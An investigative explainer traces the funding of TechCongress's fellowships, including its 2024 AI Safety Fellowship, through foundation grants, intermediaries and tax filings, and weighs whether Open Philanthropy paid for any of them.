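# Who pays for TechCongress's AI fellows

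## What TechCongress does and how its fellows are paid

TechCongress is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that pays computer scientists, engineers and other technologists to spend about a year working for members and committees of Congress. Many of them advise on artificial intelligence, and in 2024 TechCongress also recruited AI specialists for federal agencies. TechCongress pays its fellows with money from foundations and other donors. Public records show who some of those donors are and how much they gave, but rarely which fellows a given donor paid for. One possible donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and that became Coefficient Giving in 2025. It helped to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate body that places fellows in Washington, but that doesn't show that it also pays for TechCongress's fellows.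 The source of the money matters because fellows help to write bills and prepare hearings, and a donor may have a stake in AI law.

Congress has few staff of its own for this work. Lenhart (2026), a former TechCongress fellow who argues for more professional staff, reports in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that committees have just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s. The shortage is worse for AI. In October, Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is…* that House members appeared to employ nobody who worked only on AI, and that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first such person. A technologist whose salary someone else pays is therefore attractive to an office that lacks this staff.

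### Origins

Travis Moore founded TechCongress after six years on Capitol Hill, where he was legislative director to Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. He said in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that he found himself "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up" and had trouble finding experts to ask. Health and education were already well represented in Congress, he told The Fulcrum, but technology was not. He modelled TechCongress on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows, an existing programme that brings medical professionals to Congress for a year on outside pay.

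TechCongress started in late 2015, according to its *About Us* page. New America's *Travis Moore* page confirms that it was housed at the Open Technology Institute at New America, a Washington think tank, until 2021. It then became independent. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of TechCongress's politics, cites TechCongress's own site in naming the seed funders as Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and the Ford Foundation's NetGain Partnership, but gives no amount for either.

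NetGain was a joint effort of several foundations, so calling it "Ford's" is imprecise. The NetGain Partnership lists five collective grants totaling $1.25 million, including one to New America's Open Technology Institute for the TechCongress fellowship. In *How Knight's continued support for NetGain will help promote a free and accessible Internet*, the Knight Foundation announced $250,000 to New America for the launch, with two fellows in the first class. Because $250,000 is exactly a fifth of $1.25 million, the two announcements may well describe the same money, and adding them could count it twice.

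A donor that supported TechCongress before 2021, while it was at New America, will usually have listed New America as the recipient. Later grants may appear under the nonprofit's formal name, TechCongress Foundation.

### The fellows in Congress

The main programme, the Congressional Innovation Fellowship, covers technology policy in general and has two tracks. Mid-career fellows have at least eight years of experience and serve from January to December. Early-career fellows have two to six years of experience and serve from January to October. Both begin with three weeks of training in how Congress works and then spend about three weeks finding a placement. TechCongress arranges interviews, but the search is "primarily fellow-driven", according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Once placed, a fellow reports to a senior member of the office's staff and does much the same work as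 other staff, such as researching policy, drafting legislation and preparing for hearings.

TechCongress offered mid-career fellows in its 2026 cohort $96,750 a year and early-career fellows the equivalent of $73,500 a year. In May, TechCongress (2026) advertised 2027 rates of $100,600 and $78,000. The standard early-career term is ten months, so the 2027 rate of $6,500 a month comes to $65,000. Fellows also get up to $425 a month towards health insurance and smaller sums for relocation, first-month housing, travel and professional clothes.

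TechCongress had hoped to recruit up to 20 fellows for 2026, half for Democratic offices and half for Republican ones. It reported that 16 arrived in January. Its placement announcement, *Where They're Serving*, lists 15 of them, and in December TechCongress still listed the sixteenth without an office. Seven of the 15 are mid-career and eight are early-career. At the advertised rates, their stipends total roughly $1.17 million for the standard terms, excluding benefits, optional extensions and TechCongress's staff costs.

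How many of these fellows count as AI fellows depends on the definition. Nine of the 15 have AI in their published portfolios. They include a fellow with Senator Mark Warner who works on AI and the future of work, one with Senator Eric Schmitt who works on AI for national security, and one with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez whose subjects include data centres and AI regulation. A tenth handles export controls and semiconductors for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which often amounts to AI policy. The year before, eight of 14 fellows had AI in their portfolios, according to TechCongress's published list. Hardly any of these fellows work only on AI. The usual portfolio also includes privacy, energy or antitrust, so it is hard to say what share of a stipend counts as AI funding.

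By June 2026 TechCongress had placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015. That total looks sound, because TechCongress reported 123 in mid-2025 and placed another 15 in 2026. But it also reported 130 in December 2025, although no new congressional cohort had started since mid-2025, and its advice page for applicants still lists 95. Some fellows stay on as congressional staff, so donors pay for their first year and taxpayers pay their salaries after that. TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* reports that 35 had become staff by the end of 2025, including five from that year's class. One of the five, Connor Sandagata, went from a fellowship with Senator Mike Rounds to a job as policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, with AI in his portfolio.

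### The AI Safety Fellowship of 2024

In 2024 TechCongress announced a second kind of AI fellowship, the 12-month AI Safety Fellowship, which would place fellows in executive-branch agencies instead of Congress. Possible hosts were the Departments of Commerce, State, Energy and Homeland Security. The stipend was $190,000 a year, about twice what a mid-career fellow in Congress gets. Candidates needed at least seven years of work or postgraduate study in a relevant technical field. Fellows would help agencies carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance by assessing threats, advising on tests of AI models or drafting technical guidelines.

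TechCongress presented the programme as a stopgap that would show agencies the value of hiring such people themselves, and wrote that it "will not run this program again". As a precedent, it cited the one-time Congressional Digital Service Fellowship it launched in 2020, after which the House set up and paid for its own digital service.

The "AI Security Fellowship" on TechCongress's site is the AI Safety Fellowship under a new name. Its page has the same aims, duties, eligibility rules and possible agencies as the earlier page, with "security" in place of "safety" nearly everywhere, and the same start between August and September 2024. The conflict-of-interest clause on the newer page keeps the old name. TechCongress gives no date or reason for the change, and a later post by one of its interns still calls the AI Safety Fellowship a one-time programme.

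The number of people who took part is harder to pin down. TechCongress planned to place "several", and profiles on its site identify two:

- Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI systems, worked on more precise evaluations of frontier models, the most capable ones. TechCongress's *Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey* puts him at the "Center for AI Safety and Innovation". This is evidently a slip for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the name in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*; the centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.
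- Trishala Chaudhary, a former Boeing engineer, went to the Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies. TechCongress's *Trishala Chaudhary* describes work with the national laboratories on AI for American competitiveness, national security and science.

If the fellows started on schedule, the administration changed early in their terms. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and in June the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the centre named in Kwegyir-Aggrey's profile. That profile therefore dates from June 2025 or later, and it is in the past tense. Chaudhary's was still in the present tense in January 2026, some months after a fellowship that began on time would have ended. She may have stayed longer or started late, since every placement had to wait for a background check, or TechCongress may not have updated the page. Neither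 profile mentions an early end, but two cases are weak evidence for the whole group, and a fellow who lost a placement would be less likely to have a profile describing it. It is also unclear whether either agency went on to hire its fellow, which was the purpose of the placements.

### How an outside body can lawfully pay them

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which Politico has cited for outside-paid fellows in both Congress and federal agencies, fits the agencies much better. It lets a federal agency take on an employee of a university, a state or local government, or a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years at first. The employee can stay on the original employer's payroll, and the employer and the agency agree how much of the cost, if any, the agency will repay. Agencies need an arrangement like this because federal criminal law generally bars executive-branch employees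 from taking outside pay for their government work.

TechCongress does not say which legal route its agency fellows took. The 1970 act is the most likely, but they may have used guest researcher arrangements, which NIST also mentions among the ways to work with its AI centre.

The act's definition of a federal agency includes a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but does not name the offices of members or committees. The House and the Senate have their own rules for those offices. The House Ethics Manual allows an office to accept a fellow paid by an outside source if the programme has real educational value for the fellow and does not displace regular staff. The fellow's duties must also not benefit the sponsor except through what the fellow learns. Under Senate Rule 41, if someone works in the Senate for more than four weeks on outside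 pay, their supervisor must report the source and rate of that pay to the Ethics Committee. For a TechCongress fellow, the supervisor would naturally list TechCongress as the source, without mentioning the foundations that fund it.

TechCongress's instructions refer congressional fellows to the House and Senate ethics manuals and list the House code of conduct, the gift rule, the ban on solicitations and the limits on payment for speeches and articles. TechCongress also warns that a fellow may have to file a financial disclosure statement. The instructions do not mention the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

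The House's educational condition helps explain some of TechCongress's language. TechCongress's *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* describes the early-career programme as "first and foremost" an educational experience, but also tells applicants that they will perform duties similar to those of other congressional staff. These can both be true, but in an understaffed office there must be little difference between learning a staff job and filling one.

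### Terms used for the money

Whether a donor can be said to pay for AI fellows depends largely on the kind of grant. A recipient may spend general support on any of its work. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists a 40-month general support grant of $450,000 in 2026. Nobody outside TechCongress can tell whether a particular dollar of general support went to a fellow working on AI, a fellow working on energy or the rent. A project grant is for a stated programme or purpose. Democracy Fund's *New America Foundation* describes one that helped TechCongress place one more mid-career fellow in a congressional office.

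An intermediary funder passes on other people's money, so its name on a grant may hide the original donor. The NetGain grant is a mild example, since the partnership's name does not show how much each foundation contributed. The public copy of a nonprofit's yearly US tax return, Form 990, shows income and spending but usually leaves out donors' names. TechCongress's return for 2026, for example, should include Packard's money in its total income without naming Packard. Private foundations such as Packard must list the grants they make in their own yearly return, Form 990-PF, so the donor's filing is often the better place to look.

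## How to check what Open Philanthropy gave for the AI fellowships

Searches turn up no published grant to TechCongress from Open Philanthropy, under that name or Coefficient Giving, for the AI Safety Fellowship or anything else. They also turn up none from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. A large, openly announced grant is therefore unlikely. Some of their money could still have reached TechCongress indirectly, because at least two of its known donors pass on other people's money.

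### What TechCongress and the White House disclosed

The first place to look is TechCongress's page for the AI Security Fellowship, formerly called the AI Safety Fellowship. Its FAQ includes the question "How is the fellowship funded?" A saved copy of the page is missing the answer, but expanding the question on the live page may show it. The answer could name the donors or only mention philanthropy in general.

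TechCongress's other pages are less promising. In its 2024 announcement, TechCongress gave the stipend, the likely agencies and the method of selection, but didn't name a funder. *AI Safety Fellowship*, the earlier version of the page, doesn't name one either. TechCongress's current advice to congressional applicants covers topics from the clothing allowance to the use of AI in essays, but not who pays.

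TechCongress says its general policy is to take no money from technology companies or other corporations, and to let no single funder supply more than 25% of its budget. Neither rule would exclude Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, but a grant from his foundation would be private philanthropy, like the seed money Reid Hoffman reportedly gave. The 25% rule only limits the size of a grant. Based on ProPublica's figures from TechCongress's 2024 tax return, the limit would be about $720,000 if "budget" means spending and about $1.16 million if it means income. Either amount would cover the stipends of the two known AI Safety Fellows, which total $380,000 for a full year.

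In July 2024, weeks before those fellows were due to start, the White House published a fact sheet of public and private commitments to bring technologists into government. It names neither TechCongress nor Open Philanthropy, though a donor to the AI Safety Fellowship might well have announced its support there. Two of its entries are still relevant.

One is a joint pledge by the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Pivotal and the Siegel Family Endowment. They promised $7 million through 2025, including $2.25 million in 2024 for ways into public service. The eight items listed for 2024 add up to exactly $2.25 million, which leaves no unlisted money that could have gone to TechCongress. The only AI fellowships listed are those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which was to receive $250,000 for them. The fact sheet does not break down the other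 $4.75 million.

The other entry is from the Kapor Foundation, which committed nearly $1.5 million to responsible AI, part of it for "fellowships within federal agencies". The timing and setting fit the AI Safety Fellowship, but the White House did not name the programme. It could have meant another one, since the same fact sheet lists the NobleReach Foundation as placing scholars in eight agencies, five of them to work on AI. Based on this document alone, Kapor is a better candidate than Open Philanthropy, but its funding of the fellowship is unconfirmed.

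### The grant databases

Open Philanthropy's older pages are now on Coefficient Giving's site, and Good Ventures keeps its own grant records. A thorough search would use "TechCongress", "TechCongress Foundation" and "Congressional Innovation", and also "New America" for the years before 2021, because other donors recorded TechCongress grants under that name. The Ford Foundation approved $800,000 for TechCongress in August 2019 and added $250,000 in April 2020, but it lists New America as the recipient and mentions TechCongress only in the description. The Hewlett Foundation's record, *New America*, likewise lists $150,000 in October 2018 "for support of TechCongress". A search for similar grants from Good Ventures to New America finds only other funders' grants. A grant from before 2021 could have helped to pay a congressional fellow who worked on AI, but it would not show who paid for the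 2024 fellowship.

A missing entry in a grants database does not prove that no grant was made, because the database is voluntary and a funder can leave grants out or add them late. If Good Ventures paid TechCongress directly, the payment should be in its Form 990-PF for that year, so that return is the best single check on a direct grant. The return alone would not settle whether Open Philanthropy supported the fellowships, because Open Philanthropy recommends grants and the money can come from an account outside Good Ventures.

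A search by recipient can also miss an entry. The Good Ventures record of the 2022 fellowship grant, discussed below, leaves the recipient organisation field blank. Its total covers payments to individual fellows and some of their hosts, along with other costs, without separate amounts. A total like this could include a payment to a training partner without the partner's name appearing anywhere.

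The public copy of TechCongress's 2023 tax return, on the tax-data site Siviq, omits the donors, as usual, but includes a total for large private gifts. To test whether a charity has broad public support, the form totals the amount each private donor gave above 2% of the charity's total support, generally excluding gifts from government and other publicly supported charities. For TechCongress, that threshold was about $188,000 for 2021 to 2023, and gifts exceeded it by $4.63 million in all. Including the first $188,000 from each, donors above the threshold gave more than half of the $9.4 million TechCongress raised in those years. Ford and other foundations with published grants may account for much of this. The total is consistent with an undisclosed large donor but isn't evidence of one.

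### The Technology Policy Fellowship

A January 2022 Open Philanthropy grant is easy to mistake for one to TechCongress. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort of its own Technology Policy Fellowship, which gave people training, mentorship and a full-time placement in AI or biosecurity policy. It filed the grant under the focus areas of biosecurity and potential risks from advanced AI. Of the 15 fellows, two went to the Senate (one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, the other to a Commerce subcommittee), three to federal agencies and ten to think tanks and other outside organisations, none of which was TechCongress.

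Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* has the same date, amount and list of fellows. The two entries record the same grant, so adding them would count it twice. The grant works out at about $191,000 per fellow, almost the same as the AI Safety Fellowship's $190,000 stipend, but the two figures aren't comparable. Open Philanthropy's total includes money for hosts and the cost of running the programme, and the standard stipend in its call for the following year's cohort was only $105,000.

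The fellowship soon moved to Horizon. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023, describes Horizon as a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022". It says Horizon's first cohort cost nearly $3 million, evidently referring to the same grant. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico that Horizon's team worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves. He would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since then, saying the number was "in flux". Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

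In answering criticism of Horizon, both men pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress, also fund technology fellows in Congress. That comparison works best if TechCongress's money doesn't come from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman would have been taking a risk by making it if his organization was a major TechCongress donor at the time, so the remark is weak evidence against a large grant before October 2023. But in what Politico printed, Levine did not deny that Open Philanthropy gave TechCongress money, and he also said that Open Philanthropy funded "a variety of grantees working on AI policy". Because the remark dates from 2023, it is not evidence of who paid for a fellowship that TechCongress announced in 2024.

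### The unnamed training partner

The two programmes have a closer connection that has received less attention. *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's call for the 2023 cohort, names TechCongress only in a list of "analogous" programmes. But it also mentions an unnamed "institutional partner" that would help train the congressional fellows. The fellows would have three weeks of full-time training in Washington and then three weeks to find an office. The partner had placed every one of the "dozens" of people it had trained.

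This sounds a lot like TechCongress. Its fellows follow much the same schedule, and it tells applicants that no fellow has ever failed to find an office. The contact also seems to have lasted. A TechCongress post about its January 2026 orientation shows photographs of its fellows with Horizon's, on a tour of Capitol Hill and at the event where fellows meet congressional offices. TechCongress was probably the partner, and Horizon may have kept up the arrangement after it took over the fellowship, but neither the call nor the photographs prove this.

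Horizon may not have paid TechCongress anything. A training fee would normally count as programme service revenue, and TechCongress reported none in any year from 2021 to 2024, according to ProPublica. A grant would be among TechCongress's contributions. If Horizon made such a grant with money from Open Philanthropy, Horizon would be the intermediary funder, and its Form 990 should list any grant of more than $5,000 to another US organisation. The grant would most likely be for training Horizon's fellows, so it would be a financial tie between Open Philanthropy and TechCongress but would not make Open Philanthropy the source of the AI Safety Fellows' stipends.

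### Silicon Valley Community Foundation and New Venture Fund

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave TechCongress $622,825, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. The stated purpose is "Community Development", which is too broad to tie the money to AI or to any particular fellowship. The payment probably dates from 2023, because Cause IQ added the grant in March 2025, before the foundation's 2024 return would normally have been available. It would then be 17% of TechCongress's income for that year, or 13% of its 2024 income if the payment dates from 2024. A 2023 payment would have come before TechCongress announced the AI Safety Fellowship, although donors sometimes pay for a programme before it is announced.

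A community foundation of this kind manages donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to the foundation, takes the tax deduction and later recommends which charities should receive grants. The foundation makes the grant under its own name, and its tax return lists the recipient but not the donor whose fund the money came from. The return also gives one total per recipient for the year, so $622,825 could combine gifts from several donors.

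Moskovitz and Tuna could have used such a fund, but no document connects this payment to Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. The foundation manages money for many people in Silicon Valley, where a charity that sends engineers to Congress would have plenty of potential supporters.

New Venture Fund, a Washington nonprofit, is a different sort of intermediary called a fiscal sponsor. It hosts projects that have no legal entity of their own and handles their staff, accounts and grants. Impala, another nonprofit database, lists it among TechCongress's funders for 2024 but gives no amount. New Venture Fund's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports about $460 million in grants paid, $628 million in contributions received and no donor-advised funds. The grant to TechCongress therefore probably came from a hosted project or a pool of several donors' money. The return's schedule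 of grantees is the place to look for the amount and a short description of the grant's purpose, but it would not identify the original donor.

New Venture Fund hosts a Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund, and its purpose makes it a reasonable guess as a source of TechCongress's money, though InfluenceWatch does not list TechCongress among the fund's grantees. According to InfluenceWatch, which relies on sources from early 2023 or before, the fund's donors are Ford, McGovern, Pivotal, Schmidt Futures and Siegel, but not Open Philanthropy. Four of the five are the donors behind the joint pledge in the White House fact sheet. If this fund did pay TechCongress in 2024, the money was presumably separate from the $2.25 million, since TechCongress had no share of that.

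The largest grant TechCongress received in 2024 is a bigger unknown. Impala puts it at more than $1.3 million, but its public listing does not name the donor. The grant is at least 28% of the year's income, which appears to exceed the 25% limit unless TechCongress spreads a multi-year grant over several years or measures its budget differently. The donor could be one of the three that Impala names for 2024 (the Knight Foundation, New Venture Fund and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation) or another funder. For tracing the AI money, this is the most useful donor to identify first, because the grant is twice the size of the $622,825 and dates from the year the AI Safety Fellowship began.

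### How far the documents go

On this evidence, it would be wrong to write either that Open Philanthropy pays for TechCongress's AI fellows or that none of its money has ever reached TechCongress. The claims below vary in strength, and a different document would settle each of the open ones.

| Claim | Standing | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy paid for the cohort that became Horizon's first | Documented, at $2,869,940 | Already settled |
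| Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures made a direct grant to TechCongress | Unsupported | Good Ventures' Form 990-PF for each year, or a statement from Coefficient Giving |
| Open Philanthropy paid for the AI Safety Fellowship | Unsupported | The funding answer on TechCongress's live page, if it names donors |
| Open Philanthropy's money reached TechCongress through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Possible | A statement from TechCongress or from the donor who recommended the grant |
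| TechCongress trained congressional fellows for Open Philanthropy or Horizon | Probable, with any payment unknown | Horizon's Form 990, or the agreement between them |
| The Kapor Foundation paid for the AI Safety Fellowship | Possible | Kapor's list of grants for 2024 |
| New Venture Fund's grant came from its public interest technology fund | Possible | A grant list from that fund |

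## The other donors and how the AI money compares with the total

Knight, Ford, Hewlett, Packard and Democracy Fund have published grants for TechCongress worth about $8.6 million since 2018, none of it reserved for AI. Most of the money is for the congressional fellowship as a whole or for any of TechCongress's costs. The AI Safety Fellowship was small by comparison. A full year's stipends for its two known fellows would come to $380,000, or 13% of what TechCongress spent in 2024.

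### The published grants

Some of these donors mention AI when they describe TechCongress. In *TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress* (2018), the Knight Foundation announced $1 million and listed AI ethics among the fellows' subjects, along with encryption, gene editing and drones. The Hewlett Foundation's *New America For Support Of TechCongress*, a 2019 grant record, has a similar list. By 2024, Hewlett had moved AI to the top of the list, in *TechCongress For General Operating Support*. But both Hewlett grants are for general support, and Hewlett files the later one under its work on the legislative branch. The lists describe what fellows do and put no conditions on the money. Ford and Packard don't mention AI in the purposes of their grants, and neither does Democracy Fund's *Grants Database*.

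| Funder | Date | Amount | Length | Paid to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy Fund | May 2018 | $100,000 | 12 months | New America | Project: one fellowship |
| Hewlett Foundation | Oct 2018 | $150,000 | – | New America | Support of TechCongress |
| Knight Foundation | Nov 2018 | $1,000,000 | – | New America | Growth from six to 16 fellows by 2020 |
| Democracy Fund | May 2019 | $700,000 | 36 months | New America | Project: an additional mid-career fellow |
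| Ford Foundation | Aug 2019, increased Apr 2020 | $1,050,000 | 24 months | New America | Core support |
| Hewlett Foundation | Oct 2019 | $250,000 | 24 months | New America | General support for the programme |
| Hewlett Foundation | Nov 2019 | $68,034 | 12 months | TechCongress | Project: organisational planning |
| Hewlett Foundation | Oct 2021 | $250,000 | 24 months | TechCongress | General support |
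| Hewlett Foundation | May 2022 | $200,000 | 12 months | TechCongress | General support |
| Knight Foundation | May 2022 | $2,500,000 | – | TechCongress | Growth from 16 to 24 fellows a year |
| Democracy Fund | 2022 | $100,000 | – | TechCongress | General support |
| Packard Foundation | 2023 | $450,000 | 36 months | TechCongress | General support |
| Hewlett Foundation | July 2023 | $500,000 | 24 months | TechCongress | General support |
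| Ford Foundation | Nov 2023 | $615,000 | 12 months | TechCongress | General support, plus project money for hiring and sustainability |
| Hewlett Foundation | Sept 2024 | $250,000 | 24 months | TechCongress | General support |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $450,000 | 40 months | TechCongress | General support |

A dash means no reliable grant length is available. Democracy Fund, for instance, dates its 2022 grant from October 2024 to September 2024, which is impossible.

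The project grants have no more to do with AI than the general ones. Democracy Fund's $700,000 was for one more mid-career fellow, but it comes to $233,000 a year, more than twice even the 2026 stipend, so it must have covered other costs or more than one person. Hewlett's planning grant was meant to help TechCongress become a permanent, independent body, according to Hewlett's *For Organizational Planning*. Money from before 2021 generally appears under New America, but this grant does not.

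Knight's *Communities* page and TechCongress both put Knight's 2022 grant at $2.5 million, while the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021), puts it at $2.25 million. Knight and the directory both give the date as 25 May 2022, so this is almost certainly one grant. The $2.5 million figure is more reliable because it comes from both the donor and the recipient, whereas the directory still listed New America as TechCongress's parent organisation after an update in December 2024.

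The larger figure, $2.5 million, also fits better with Knight's total since 2015, which FedScoop put at $3.9 million in an article that TechCongress reposted. Together with Knight's launch money and its 2018 grant, it adds up to $3.75 million, which is $150,000 short of that total. With the smaller figure, $2.25 million, the gap would be $400,000.

Knight gave no length for the 2022 grant, but the targets suggest about five years. Cohorts were to grow to 24 fellows, and FedScoop reported a plan for about 120 more fellows, which is five cohorts of that size. Over five years, the grant comes to $500,000 a year, or about $21,000 per planned fellow, so other donors would have had to pay most of each stipend. Cohorts didn't grow as planned, with only 14 fellows serving in 2025 and 16 starting in 2026. TechCongress had placed 65 people by May 2022 and nearly 140 by June 2026, so it has added about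 75 of the planned 120.

At least one more foundation, the Siegel Family Endowment, has supported TechCongress without publishing an amount. It is the foundation of David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma. The endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023) is a case study of TechCongress as one of its grantees. In a separate announcement of more than $16.3 million in grants, the endowment names TechCongress among its "additional investments" in public interest technology but leaves it out of the list of recipients. That list includes the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund, the pooled fund at New Venture Fund that may have paid TechCongress in 2024, so the endowment's support could have been a direct grant, a share of the pooled money or both.

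Searches found no grants from these donors dated 2025 and only one dated 2026, from Packard. It continues Packard's support at $135,000 a year, down from $150,000.

### Income, spending and reserves

ProPublica has figures from TechCongress's tax returns for its first four years as an independent nonprofit.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Surplus | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
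| 2021 | $2,491,310 | $543,478 | $1,954,532 | $2,022,518 |
| 2022 | $3,246,881 | $2,369,459 | $877,422 | $3,299,941 |
| 2023 | $3,657,826 | $2,472,633 | $1,185,770 | $4,485,711 |
| 2024 | $4,627,000 | $2,894,706 | $1,733,017 | $6,218,728 |

From 2022 to 2024, contributions grew by 43% and spending by 22%. TechCongress ended 2024 with net assets equal to about 26 months of spending at that year's rate. Some of this may not be available to spend freely, because net assets can include grants that donors have promised but not yet paid and money that donors have restricted to a purpose or a later year. The balance sheet in the full return shows both, so it is a good place to look for money held for a particular programme.

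In one year, 2022, net assets rose by $1.28 million although the surplus was only $877,000. The other $400,000 must be another adjustment, perhaps a correction to the 2021 accounts. The full 2022 return has a section that should explain it.

Published grants awarded directly to TechCongress from 2021 to 2024 total $4.87 million, or 35% of the $14.02 million it received in those years. Adding the $622,825 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation brings the share to 39%. These shares are approximate, because some of the grants may have continued to pay out after 2024, and some of the 2021 income may have come from older grants that New America handed over. About $8.5 million has no named donor in the published records, and that money could easily include a grant reserved for AI.

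The 2025 return was due by mid-November 2026 even with an extension, so it should now exist, but searches found no figures from it. For the AI Safety Fellowship, it matters more than the 2024 return, because most of a term that began on time would have fallen in 2025. Part III of the form requires a nonprofit to describe its three largest programmes and give the cost of each. If either return lists the AI Safety Fellowship separately, the reported cost would replace the estimate below. Cause IQ's summary of TechCongress's programmes covers only the congressional ones.

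### The cost of the AI Safety Fellowship

The table uses the $190,000 stipend that TechCongress offered to calculate totals for the two known fellows and for three fellows, in case there was another without a profile.

| Step | Two fellows | Three fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Stipends for a full year | $380,000 | $570,000 |
| As a share of 2024 spending | 13% | 20% |
| Part falling in 2024, with a start on 1 September | $126,667 | $190,000 |
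| That part as a share of 2024 spending | 4% | 7% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it sets four months of stipends against the year in which TechCongress would have paid them. Starting on 1 August would raise the figure for two fellows to about 5%, while a slow background check would lower it. The figures exclude benefits, recruitment and staff time, and are calculated as if no agency repaid part of the cost.

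The tax returns may show these payments. TechCongress's wages for people other than executives rose by $129,256 in 2024, very close to four months' pay for two AI Safety Fellows. If the fellows went to their agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, they would have been TechCongress employees, and their pay would probably have appeared on that line. But the match could easily be a coincidence, since Ford's 2023 grant was partly for hiring new staff.

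No published grant is specifically for AI, so the documented AI share of contributions is zero. A gift that exactly covered the two stipends would have been 8% of 2024 contributions. Impala lists an unidentified grant of more than $1.3 million for 2024, which would have paid nearly seven AI Safety Fellows for a year. That grant was probably for more than the AI Safety Fellowship, unless the programme was much larger than the profiles suggest or had high running costs.

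The congressional programme also pays for AI work, and probably for more of it over time. The nine 2026 fellows with AI in their portfolios receive between $587,000 and $800,000 in stipends, depending on how many are mid-career. That is between half and just over two thirds of the roughly $1.17 million in stipends for the whole group. These amounts overstate the spending on AI, because few of the nine work only on AI. If AI took up a third of their time, its share of their stipends would be about $200,000 to $270,000. At that rate, the AI share for two cohorts would be about as much as the two AI Safety Fellows cost, or more.

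### Mistakes that distort the comparison

Knight's $2.5 million grant, spread over five years, is $500,000 a year, or 21% of TechCongress's spending in 2022 and 17% in 2024. The full grant equals 77% of TechCongress's contributions in 2022, but that figure overstates its dependence on Knight because it compares five years of funding with one year of income.

The tax return doesn't correct for this and may make it worse. Under US accounting rules, a nonprofit generally records the full amount of an unconditional grant as income when the donor promises it, even if the money arrives over several years. Some donors also pay up front. Cause IQ lists Packard's 36-month grant at the full $450,000, so Packard apparently paid it all at once. That is 12% of contributions in 2023, but the grant was meant to provide only $150,000 a year. Spending is usually a steadier basis for comparison than income,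 as long as the grant is counted at its yearly rate.

Even a one-year grant's share can depend on what it is measured against. Ford's $615,000 was 17% of contributions in 2023, 25% of spending that year and 21% of spending in 2024. This makes TechCongress's limit on any one funder's share hard to check from outside. The limit is 25% of its budget on its own site, but 20% in a copy of its text on a job board. Ford's grant would meet a 20% limit measured against contributions but not one measured against spending.

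Hewlett has given TechCongress five general grants since 2019, worth $1.45 million in total. These helped to pay for an organisation whose fellows often work on AI, but they don't belong in the AI total, even where Hewlett's description mentions AI. TechCongress doesn't have to spend general support on fellows. In October 2025, for example, it helped to run a two-day forum in Washington for science and technology fellowship programmes from 13 states.

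Money that passes through intermediaries can easily be counted two or three times. In April 2024 Ford approved $2,103,000 for the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund at New Venture Fund, to last until December 2025. Three months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Commitments from Across Technology Ecosystem* (2024) included the $7 million joint pledge by Ford and three other donors, which also ran through 2025. Ford's grant may well have been its share of that pledge. If the fund then gave TechCongress a hypothetical $200,000, adding Ford's grant or the pledge to that amount would credit TechCongress with millions that went to other organisations.

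Duplicate records are a simpler source of double counting. Hewlett's October 2021 grant appears on two pages with the same date, amount and length, and Hewlett's planning grant also has two pages. Cause IQ's entries for Ford and Packard match the 2023 grants in those foundations' databases. The safest method is to count only what TechCongress received, and to treat two records as one grant when the donor, amount and date match.

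## How to judge whether funders influence the fellows

No public record shows a donor choosing a TechCongress fellow, picking a fellow's office or directing a fellow's work. TechCongress refuses money from companies, which some similar programmes accept. It is weaker on disclosure, as searches turn up no full list of its donors. Its website doesn't name Horizon as a donor, though Horizon gave it $240,000 and had itself started with Open Philanthropy's money.

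### The objection and the replies

Tim Stretton directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He argued in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft bills or brief lawmakers where the funder could gain. In his view, such work creates a conflict of interest even if the fellow does nothing wrong. He was talking about Horizon's fellows. Open Philanthropy, which paid for them, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

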